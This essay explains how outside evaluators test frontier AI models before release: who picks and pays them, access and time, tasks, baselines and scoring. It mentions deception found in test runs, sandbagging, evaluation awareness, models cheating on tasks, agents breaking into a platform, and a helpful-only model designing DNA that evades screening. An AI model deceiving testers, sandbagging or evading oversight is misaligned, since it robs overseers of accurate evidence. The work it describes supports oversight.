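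The staffing objection is weaker than it looks, at least for narrow tasks. In early 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later did much the same at OpenAI. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), METR now has six people inside Anthropic, and the company can't veto their conclusions. Six people can investigate a few important questions properly, but they can't watch a whole company, and Gyges is right that nobody should describe their work as doing so.

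*Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's correction about its GPT-4 work, which had already disclaimed "meaningful oversight or accountability". Amodei made the comparison with bank supervisors, so part of the criticism should be directed at him. But that doesn't answer the point about authority, and neither would a larger staff or funding with fewer conflicts of interest.

### Lessons from financial audit and credit ratings

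Other industries have relied for decades on assessors paid by the companies they assess. A company pays its auditor, for example, to check its accounts for the benefit of investors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed a year later, after Andersen had approved accounts that badly misstated its finances.

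The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 kept the system but added safeguards. It set up a board to inspect and discipline audit firms, stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and transferred the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. If an auditor took a senior finance job at a client without first waiting a year, their old firm could no longer audit that client. AI evaluation has voluntary versions of some of these rules, but no equivalent of the inspection board.

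Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay, had a similar problem. The companies that issued securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to many securities built from American mortgages, and it later downgraded 83% of them, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Bad assumptions about house prices also contributed to the failure.

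A good credit rating was very valuable because banks and pension funds had rules about which grades they could hold. An AI evaluation rarely gives access to a market in this way at present, so developers have less reason to shop for a favourable one. That would change if a law, an insurer or a large customer began to require a good result. Rules on who chooses and pays evaluators would be easier to introduce before that happens.

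### A clearinghouse for evaluators

One proposal would take both choices away from developers. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal body that would stand between developers and the organisations that audit them. The clearinghouse would have four functions:

1. It would give the government direct oversight of AI auditing firms.
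2. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
3. It would collect fees from developers that opt in, and use them to support auditors, including new ones.
4. It would assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary.

This goes further than financial audit, where companies still choose and pay their auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers some evidence that it could work. Factories there used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. In the experiment, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some factories instead got auditors who were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool and subject to repeat checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to cut their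 pollution. However, an AI model's abilities are much harder to measure than smoke from a chimney, and repeat checks would be harder to carry out.

The scheme's fees are opt-in, so the developers with most to hide could stay out unless customers or regulators came to expect participation. Political pressure could also be a problem. Garcia and Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence, so they want private auditors to do the assessing. But an administration that wanted a favorable result could still put pressure on the clearinghouse, which would accredit the auditors and assign their jobs.

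Accreditation also needs criteria, and if the clearinghouse set them too early, it could lock in weak tests or favour established evaluators over newcomers. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the same question of what qualifications and independence evaluators should have. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns more generally that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people.

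Neutral assignment works best when many auditors could do the job equally well, but only a handful of organisations can currently assess whether a frontier model is scheming. Many of them share funders and former colleagues, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule might leave no auditor eligible.

Security would be another obstacle. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and, in a later incident, had probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. Developers can currently refuse to work with an evaluator whose security they don't trust, and they are unlikely to give up that choice unless the clearinghouse checks security at least as carefully as they do. Such checks would raise costs for the small newcomers the clearinghouse is supposed to support.

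## Agreeing access and time

Once a developer has chosen an evaluator, the two sides negotiate what the evaluator will see and for how long. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a January 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, divides these terms into access to the model, information about it, and time. A shortage of any one can spoil a test. Three days may be too short to make use of even the best version of a model, and an evaluator who has a month with a version that refuses half the questions may still be unsure what the model can do.

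### Access to the model

With black-box access, an evaluator can test whether a model performs a task or whether a known jailbreak works on it. The developer takes little risk, since the evaluator learns almost nothing about how the model works. The main weakness is that nobody can try every prompt. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

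They also classify some kinds of access that ordinary users don't get as black-box, because the evaluator still works only with the model's inputs and outputs. These include access to earlier checkpoints, helpful-only models and the chain of thought (which other writers often class as grey-box), as well as the ability to switch off the filters around the model. "Black-box" can therefore describe a test of the public product or a much deeper one.

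Testing a helpful-only version of a model shows what someone could do with the model if its safeguards failed. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, one task asks the model to design DNA sequences that get past the checks DNA manufacturers run on orders. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused, but the helpful-only version, also known as "railfree", got the highest score of any model SecureBio had tested. Without the helpful-only version, SecureBio would have learned nothing about the model's ability at this task. Sharing such a version is a security risk, because it will also help a dishonest evaluator or a thief with an evaluator's password.

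However, the helpful-only version is the wrong one for studying how the released model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5's reasoning model acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs, and the helpful-only version in 28%. Apollo designed the tests to provoke deception, so neither figure describes ordinary use, but the gap shows how far the two versions can differ.

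Access to a model's chain of thought helps testers explain why it failed a task. The reasoning may show whether the model couldn't do the task, refused, or underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). METR ran an automated monitor on GPT-5's reasoning from 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. But if the reasoning leaks, it could help a competitor train a similar model, and it may contain hazardous details that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI gave Apollo rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning.

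Grey-box access usually includes log-probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and a log-probability is the logarithm of that number. Suppose a model picks the right option on a multiple-choice question half the time. An evaluator with log-probabilities can read that 50% from a single query. One who sees only the answers has to estimate it by asking repeatedly, and after 100 attempts the standard error is still √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points.

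Access to log-probabilities matters more when the behaviour being tested is rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a test of 1,000 attempts will miss it about 90% of the time. An evaluator who can look up the probability of that answer doesn't have to wait for it to appear. This helps less with models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning, which changes from run to run. The security risk is that log-probabilities can help someone reverse-engineer the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used them to work out hidden details of a model's size and architecture.

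Fine-tuning lets the evaluator test what the model could do after further training, for example to stop refusing requests or to specialise in virology. This matters most when the public will also be able to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning also gives a more reliable upper limit on the model's abilities than prompting does. But it leaves the evaluator with training data that removes safeguards, and a criminal could use that data if it leaked.

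White-box access gives evaluators the model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it processes a prompt, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect its output. Evaluators can use gradients to search for jailbreaks systematically. They can also train a simple detector, called a probe, to look for signs of deception in the activations. Apollo Research (2026) wants this access because of evaluation awareness, which means that a model may recognize when it is being tested. Someone who sees only the model's answers can't tell whether it would have answered the same way outside a test.

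White-box access also carries the greatest risk, because an outsider might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or steal its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from models whose weights are public.

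### How refusals hide ability

Suppose testers give a model 100 tasks. It solves 30, fails 30 and refuses the other 40. Its true ability could be anywhere from 30%, if it couldn't have done any of the tasks it refused, to 70%, if it could have done all of them. The test can't narrow this range, and its width always equals the share of tasks refused.

Evaluators sometimes leave out the refusals and divide the tasks solved by the tasks attempted, which here gives 30 out of 60, or 50%. This "refusal-corrected" score assumes the refused tasks were about as hard as the rest. That may be wrong, since models tend to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which may be unusually hard or easy.

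SecureBio repeatedly ran into this problem in its April 2026 tests of GPT-5.5. For comparison, SecureBio reported how an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, did on a test of rare biological knowledge. GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions and scored 63.2% on the rest, so its score without refusals could have been anywhere from 53% to 69%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on a test about dangerous human pathogens, which leaves a range too wide to be useful.

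Refusals can also change which model appears to be ahead. On a test of laboratory methods, GPT-5.5 answered everything and scored 56.2%. Opus 4 scored higher on the questions it answered but refused more than half, so the results don't show which model has more knowledge of these methods.

OpenAI disabled its biological content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model still refused most of the tasks in a series on protein design because it had also learned to refuse during training. In one task, it stated a refusal in every run but often went on to supply much of what SecureBio had asked for, presenting it as a safer alternative. Scoring every stated refusal as zero would have underestimated what a user could get from the model.

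Two months later, SecureBio also got the railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A railfree version is the best solution to the problem, and providing one takes the developer little extra work if its own staff already use one. An evaluator that can't get one should publish the refusal rate beside the score. When deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, the cautious choice is to use the top of the range.

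### Information and the assurance checklist

Charnock and colleagues sort the information an evaluator may need into four groups: the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, the developer's own test results, and the model's safeguards. Some of this information helps the evaluator avoid simple mistakes. A model may fail to answer because its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, tells it not to. An evaluator who has read the prompt can spot this. Other information, such as the settings at which a filter blocks a request, helps evaluators find weak points but would also help attackers.

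Evaluators need to know some things that they can't test from outside the developer, or can't test at all. For its GPT-5 evaluation, METR drew up an "assurance checklist" of questions for OpenAI to answer. The system card summarises the answers, grouping them under three assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on.

The first assumption was that training had not encouraged the model to mislead its testers. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. Such pressure would have made METR's reading of that reasoning much less reliable.

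METR also assumed that GPT-5 was not much better than existing models at sandbagging or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the abilities METR measured fit the trend for the amount of computing power used in training, and that it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed.

Finally, METR needed to know whether its results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers had seen. OpenAI said it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and of no internal tools or elicitation techniques that would drastically improve the model's performance. The second answer addresses a common weakness of outside tests, which is that a model may score low only because the evaluator lacks the developer's better tools for using it.

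METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Transformer for its article *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better evaluation science had made the GPT-5 test more meaningful than earlier ones.

The checklist is an easy way to get information that would otherwise be unavailable, but the reliability of the answers depends on the people giving them. OpenAI has an interest in giving reassuring answers, and phrases such as "no known evidence" cover only what its staff knew or looked for. METR could not check most of the answers itself. Readers can't judge the precise wording either, because METR redacted it from the public report, as METR's Lucas Sato confirmed on the forum LessWrong.

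Even so, written answers are more useful than informal assurances, because a company that gave a false answer would leave a record that an employee or a later evaluator could expose. METR has continued the practice. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists updated answers to a later questionnaire among the things OpenAI supplied, and says OpenAI also told it about incidents inside the company, which gave METR something more concrete than a general assurance. The next improvement would be to let evaluators see the documents behind the most important answers.

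### Access levels and the EU Code

The EU has the most detailed official provisions on access. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code, which also expects signatories to use outside evaluators in most cases, lists what a team testing a model should get:

- **Model access** that is adequate for the test. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, raw output scores, the chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.
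- **Information** such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time** to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources**, including enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can find out whether a software bug or a refusal has lowered a score.

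"Appropriate" can be read in many ways. The Code recognises three standards that a measure might meet: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each standard.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and control over filters | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients, unrestricted fine-tuning methods and full access to the filters |
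| Information | Mostly minimal, such as the system prompt, topics excluded from training and brief statements about internal tests | Adds the developer's testing methods and more detail on deployment | Adds full internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Releases that depend on the test results |

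The levels give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary. Readers would learn far more from a system card that listed "AL2 model access, AL1 information, eight days" than from a statement that outsiders had tested the model. The paper allows developers to mix levels in this way. Charnock and colleagues think frontier companies could offer AL2 now, because existing legal and technical protections can handle most of the risks.

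The paper's mapping to the Code is an interpretation, and parts of it are debatable. It puts activations and gradients in AL3, beyond the current state of the art, but the Code lists both among the things an evaluation team should have where appropriate. A regulator could reasonably ask for them in a test of sandbagging without considering the request innovative. The paper also treats 20 business days as a minimum requirement, while the Code's wording is softer. If AL1 describes best practice, few developers are following it on testing time.

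Practice has also changed since January 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, which would go beyond AL3 in some respects. Mowshowitz welcomes the four agreements OpenAI signed in November but thinks they fall short of that pledge.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

Besides theft of the model, developers worry that an evaluator working with several companies could unintentionally carry one company's methods to another, just by knowing what works. Hackers also target outsiders' accounts, and METR has had a key stolen.

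Other industries already have ways of protecting sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, and logs of who opened which files. Confidentiality agreements can set out what evaluators may repeat. For the most sensitive documents, a developer can set up a reading room on its premises and screen everyone who enters. These measures take staff time, so the paper recommends appointing one person to deal with the evaluator. Standard terms such as AEF-1 could shorten the negotiations.

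The model can be a security risk too. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident in UK AISI's testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The company said that failures in security controls and the model's behaviour both contributed. An agreement for cyber tests therefore has to cover both who can log in and how the evaluator will contain the model.

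Evaluators also have secrets to protect, including their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which could then score well from memory. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls protecting both sides "mutual privacy". The EU Code partly provides this by barring developers from storing or analysing an evaluator's inputs and outputs without permission.

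Evaluators may hold back their best questions if the developer can keep them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some outside organisations withheld private test questions when testing the public version of Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. Anthropic's filters also refused some prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and testers couldn't easily tell which model they had measured. These were tests of a released product, but an access agreement should settle whether the developer may keep prompts and answers, and how its filters will handle test prompts, before any test begins.

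Technology may eventually remove some of the need for trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a pilot that used cryptographically secure environments. Such systems are designed to run a private test on a model without showing either side the other's secrets. One version, the secure enclave, is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. In early 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought these tools still needed to become more efficient for very large models, and noted that secure enclaves required all parties to be online at once. They also suit fixed sets of questions better than open-ended work, where an expert must read each answer before choosing the next question.

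### How long evaluators get

Developers and evaluators don't always publish how long a test lasted. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists periods published in system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model, spot-checked it, and warns that it may not be representative. The table combines entries from this list with figures from other sources. The weekday counts don't account for public holidays.

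| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time before release | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 to 17 | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | FAR.AI | One week | 5 | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | 5 at most | Charnock and colleagues |
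| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 9 or 10 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Length not given in METR's report | Unknown | METR |
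| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | 0 | eWeek |

All the known periods are shorter than the Code's 20 business days, and most are less than a third as long. Evaluators commonly work in far less time than the Code's drafters thought most tests need. A shorter period isn't in itself a violation, because the Code's figure is an example and the Code dates from July 2025, after GPT-4.5 came out. For Opus 4.6, Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment.

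GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday, July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on Friday, August 1, a span of 17 weekdays counting both dates. Three more weekdays passed before OpenAI released the model on Thursday, August 7, for a total of 20.

GPT-5 therefore met the Code's figure if that figure covers all the time between first access and release, but not if it covers only the evaluation, which METR and OpenAI both describe as lasting three weeks. It's unclear whether METR still had access during the last few days. OpenAI had only three full working days between receiving the preliminary results and releasing the model, which is enough to adjust a filter but probably not to retrain a model.

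The word "days" can be ambiguous. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini listed METR's work as 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. Both figures would be right if OpenAI was counting working days. Agreements and system cards would be clearer if they gave the start and end dates of access, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5.

The June 2026 executive order provides for up to 30 days of government access, which contain 20 to 22 weekdays. The Code's figure is almost the same, but it is a minimum.

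Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much work got done. FAR.AI's week with GPT-5 involved 80 hours of attacks on its safeguards, about a week's full-time work for two people. OpenAI separately contracted 19 people with biology PhDs, who spent about 380 hours attacking the same model over ten days. SecureBio's three experts spent about 22 hours in conversation with GPT-5.5 while automated tests ran. Adding people can speed up some kinds of work, such as trying out many attacks, but does little to speed up work in which each step depends on the last, such as building a new test, finding out why it failed and running it again.

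Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities. They think better access can make up for some of the lack of time. Log-probabilities reduce the number of attempts a test needs, and good information about the model saves evaluators from working things out for themselves. But an evaluator with three days won't get through hundreds of pages of internal results.

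### Testing a different version from the one released

An evaluator who starts early may be testing a version the public will never use, as happened with GPT-4. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint, and UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio received several checkpoints and published results for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". SecureBio words this carefully because an outside tester normally has to take the developer's word that the version it tested matches the one on sale. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post on how such testing could work, proposes that the two versions should be "extremely similar" but says that verifying this is itself difficult.

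A developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights it gave the evaluator and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version, which would reveal any change to the weights. Someone independent would still have to confirm that the developer was running those weights for its customers, and the fingerprint wouldn't cover the system prompt or the filters around the model. Evaluators can also repeat a few of their tests on the public product. A large difference in the results would be a warning sign, although the public version's refusals could also cause such a difference.

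Testing only the final version can be too late to address risks that arise during development. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. METR made a similar point about GPT-5, which it was studying for risks including misuse of the model inside OpenAI and theft of its weights. If METR had found that those risks were serious, the best time to act would already have passed by the time its access began.

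The sensible arrangement is to give evaluators an early checkpoint for building and debugging their tests, then the final version for a shorter set of repeat tests. This would make the long periods in the Code easier to achieve. Comparing the two sets of results would also show whether the model had become more dangerous between versions. For replication, evaluators would need to keep access to the version they tested after a newer one replaced it.

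### The developer's case for short windows

Developers have good reasons to keep tests short. An unreleased model earns no revenue, and competitors may release theirs first. Staff have to answer the evaluator's questions and monitor its access, often during the busiest weeks before a launch. Every extra week also gives hackers more time to steal an evaluator's password. If the developer keeps improving the model during a 20-day test, the results may describe a version it has already replaced.

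A short test may also be enough when little has changed. An evaluator that tested the previous model already has its tests built and knows what to look for. METR thought its conclusions about GPT-5 held with some margin and would probably still hold after an improvement no bigger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. If that's right, the next small update should need less testing. The EU Code similarly lets developers skip outside evaluation for models that are demonstrably no riskier than an earlier one.

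Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI says its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 was more intensive than for any earlier release and would continue while people used the model. Testing after release works reasonably well for filters but is less reassuring about dangerous abilities, because someone may misuse the model before the tests are complete. It hardly works at all for a model with public weights, since the developer can't take back copies people have downloaded.

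These arguments support short tests of minor updates much better than short tests of major new models. Whether longer testing delays a release also depends on when the testing starts. A developer that brought in evaluators a month earlier could give them more time without moving the release date, although its staff would have to support them for longer.

The release date doesn't always explain why a test was short. SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5 ended on April 9, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on April 23. OpenAI needed some of those two weeks to consider the findings and prepare the launch. But if it had left access open until the day before release, SecureBio would have had 15 weekdays instead of six. That might have been enough to investigate the protein-design tasks where the model's refusals had prevented a clear answer.

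## Running the tests

A capability test follows much the same steps whether it covers hacking or biology. The evaluator decides what harm it is worried about and how much ability would be cause for concern. It then chooses tasks, finds out how well people do on them, gets the best performance it can from the model and scores the results. It reads the transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did. Finally, it works out how uncertain the results are and writes a conclusion. Tests of safeguards and of behaviour follow the same order, but measure different things and often need a different version of the model.

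### The harm and the threshold

An evaluator starts with a particular way a model could cause harm, because nobody can test whether a model is "dangerous" in general. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, it looked at AI research and development (AI R&D). The worry is that if AI did most of this work, models could improve faster than people could learn to control them. METR tried to assess whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

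Testing the model can help an evaluator check the first claim but hardly helps with the second, which is about how fast a company was working. For that, the evaluator needs the company's records or interviews with its staff.

Evaluators also need a number for "dramatically." Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 uses a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. A very good coding model is not enough to produce that doubling. Suppose that writing code is half of a research team's work and a model makes it ten times faster. The other half takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 55% of the original time and the team works only about 1.8 times as fast. An evaluator who tested only coding would see a tenfold improvement and could easily overestimate the effect on research.

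It is best to set the threshold for a worrying result before running any tests. Otherwise, people who have seen the results can raise the threshold to just above what the model scored.

### Choosing tasks

METR tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks, with API access for 10 business days. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It is a small piece of real AI research, and the evaluator can measure the result objectively. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests how well a model reasons about conceptual arguments, which has no comparable objective measure.

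A model can be much better at tasks with clear right answers than at open-ended ones. Claude Mythos 5 had solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on a more open-ended research task, METR (2026) saw it make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Researchers need both kinds of skill, so testing only on tasks with clear right answers would make a model look closer to replacing them than it is.

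The tasks also have to be hard enough. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but didn't find one. If a model completes nearly all of a test's tasks, the result sets only a lower limit on its ability. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set an upper limit by testing alone. The problem has grown since then, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

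Biology tests often combine many short questions with a few long tasks. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included four sets of questions, among them the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. In two further sets of tasks, the model worked as an agent, using software to design DNA fragments or proteins. Three biologists also questioned the model by hand. The short questions give precise scores but mainly measure knowledge. The agent tasks are closer to what someone planning harm would have to do, but there were only twelve. OpenAI also lists separate biology evaluations of GPT-5.5 by CAISI.

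Questions lose their value if the model has seen them in training. SecureBio keeps some questions that it shares with nobody and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the others. A model that did much better on the shared questions would probably have memorised some of them. SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that developers can search for to keep the questions out of their training data.

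### Human baselines

A score of 52% is hard to judge without something to compare it to. When SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio had seen only one other model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, outscore every expert.

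These comparisons are limited because experts are expensive and busy, so they often answer only some of the questions. In another SecureBio test, on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, only one expert beat the model in the comparison of individual questions, and that expert had answered just two. SecureBio had expert baselines for only three of the nine protein-design tasks.

Comparing a model with experts also doesn't directly measure the harm, which depends on how much better a person does with the model than without it. A model that knows more virology than a virologist may still be of little use to a beginner who can't handle a pipette, and an expert may gain a lot from a model that knows less than they do. Measuring the improvement takes an experiment in which only some participants can use the model, and SecureBio would have struggled to fit one into the eight days it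 had with GPT-5.5.

### Getting the best performance from the model

Elicitation matters most when the result is reassuring. A success shows that the model can do the task, but after a failure, someone with better tools or more patience might still get it to succeed.

For its question sets, SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting, which lets the model think longer before it answers. For the agent tasks, it used a harness, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. GPT-5.5 reasoned well about the biology but sometimes made simple mistakes with its tools, such as submitting a program with the wrong indentation. A user could correct a mistake like that in seconds, so a failing score caused by one is poor evidence of how much the model could help a person.

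Developers know their own models best and can give useful advice. For the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex harness and suggested to SecureBio how to get the model to perform at its best. SecureBio kept control of its own methods. An evaluator should take such advice but also try its own methods, since the developer may not have found the best ones and has little reason to want a high score on a test of bioweapons knowledge.

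Safeguards can also hold a score down, which is why evaluators ask for helpful-only models.

### Scoring and reading transcripts

A computer can score some tasks by itself, for example by checking whether a program works. For questions with several correct options, SecureBio requires the model to pick every correct option and no others. Five options allow 31 possible answers, so a guess is rarely right. Written answers are harder to score. In its 96-question test of specialist knowledge, SecureBio checks them against a list of things a good answer must contain and a list of things it must not.

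Scoring rules can be wrong. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes cases in which agents lost marks for aiming for the score that the instructions had told them to reach. Someone who looked only at the total scores would have underestimated the agents' abilities.

Evaluators read all or a sample of the transcripts. They may find that a model failed because it refused the task or the software broke, rather than because it lacked the ability, or that it succeeded by cheating, getting the marks without doing the task. Transcripts also show what kinds of mistakes a model makes. METR reported that Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks, which matters to anyone deciding whether it could run a research project unsupervised.

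### METR's time horizon

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, and it is hard to tell from a percentage what a model can do in the real world. METR addresses this by measuring time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A model with a four-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may need only ten minutes.

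METR estimates it as follows:

1. It collects software tasks that range from a few seconds' work to many hours' work. It pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take. For tasks that nobody has completed, it estimates the time.
2. It runs the model several times on each task and records every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
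4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the time horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the fraction is 1/2. The fitting procedure picks the values of H and b that make the recorded successes and failures most likely.

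Suppose H is four hours and b is 1. The model then has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 16-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is one hour. For anyone who wants to rely on the model for unsupervised work, the time horizon at a success rate of 80% or higher is the more useful figure. Someone worried about misuse may care more about the 50% time horizon, because an attacker can often try again.

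To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and attempts, fits the curve to each sample, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The ranges are wide. In November 2025, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In June 2026, it estimated about 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a range from 5 to 40 hours, but it did not consider even that range reliable because the estimate depended so much on how it counted cheating.

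The estimates also depend on the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and new testing software. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time for horizons from 2024 onwards fell from 109 days to 89, which means growth of about 17-fold a year instead of about 10-fold. Forecasts based on this trend should therefore allow for considerable error.

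A wide range can still be good enough for a decision. Even the top of the range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was less than six hours, and doing a frontier laboratory's research would require completing projects that last weeks. METR could therefore judge, without knowing the horizon precisely, that the model added little risk from automated AI research or from a model copying itself and operating on its own. By GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of the range had reached a full working week, and METR had to give more weight to other evidence, such as benchmark scores from OpenAI.

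The measure works best in the middle of the range of tasks. If a model completes nearly everything, there are too few failures to show where the curve falls to 50%, and the horizon becomes a guess about tasks METR doesn't have. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions, a definite end, and no need to work with colleagues.

### How uncertain a score is

Published margins of error often leave out part of the uncertainty. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's virology score as 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points, after at least ten runs through the questions. A margin that small appears to cover only the variation between runs. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the virology questions SecureBio might have written, a different set could easily have moved the score by two or three points. For the test with 96 questions, the shift could be about five points.

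Adding questions helps with this problem much more than repeating them does. Ten runs through 322 questions produce 3,220 answers, but they don't solve the problem because a model that gets a question wrong once will usually get it wrong again.

This uncertainty matters little for the comparison with experts, who scored far lower than the models. It matters more when ranking models that are a few points apart, although it helps that the models answered the same questions.

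### No successes in 60 attempts

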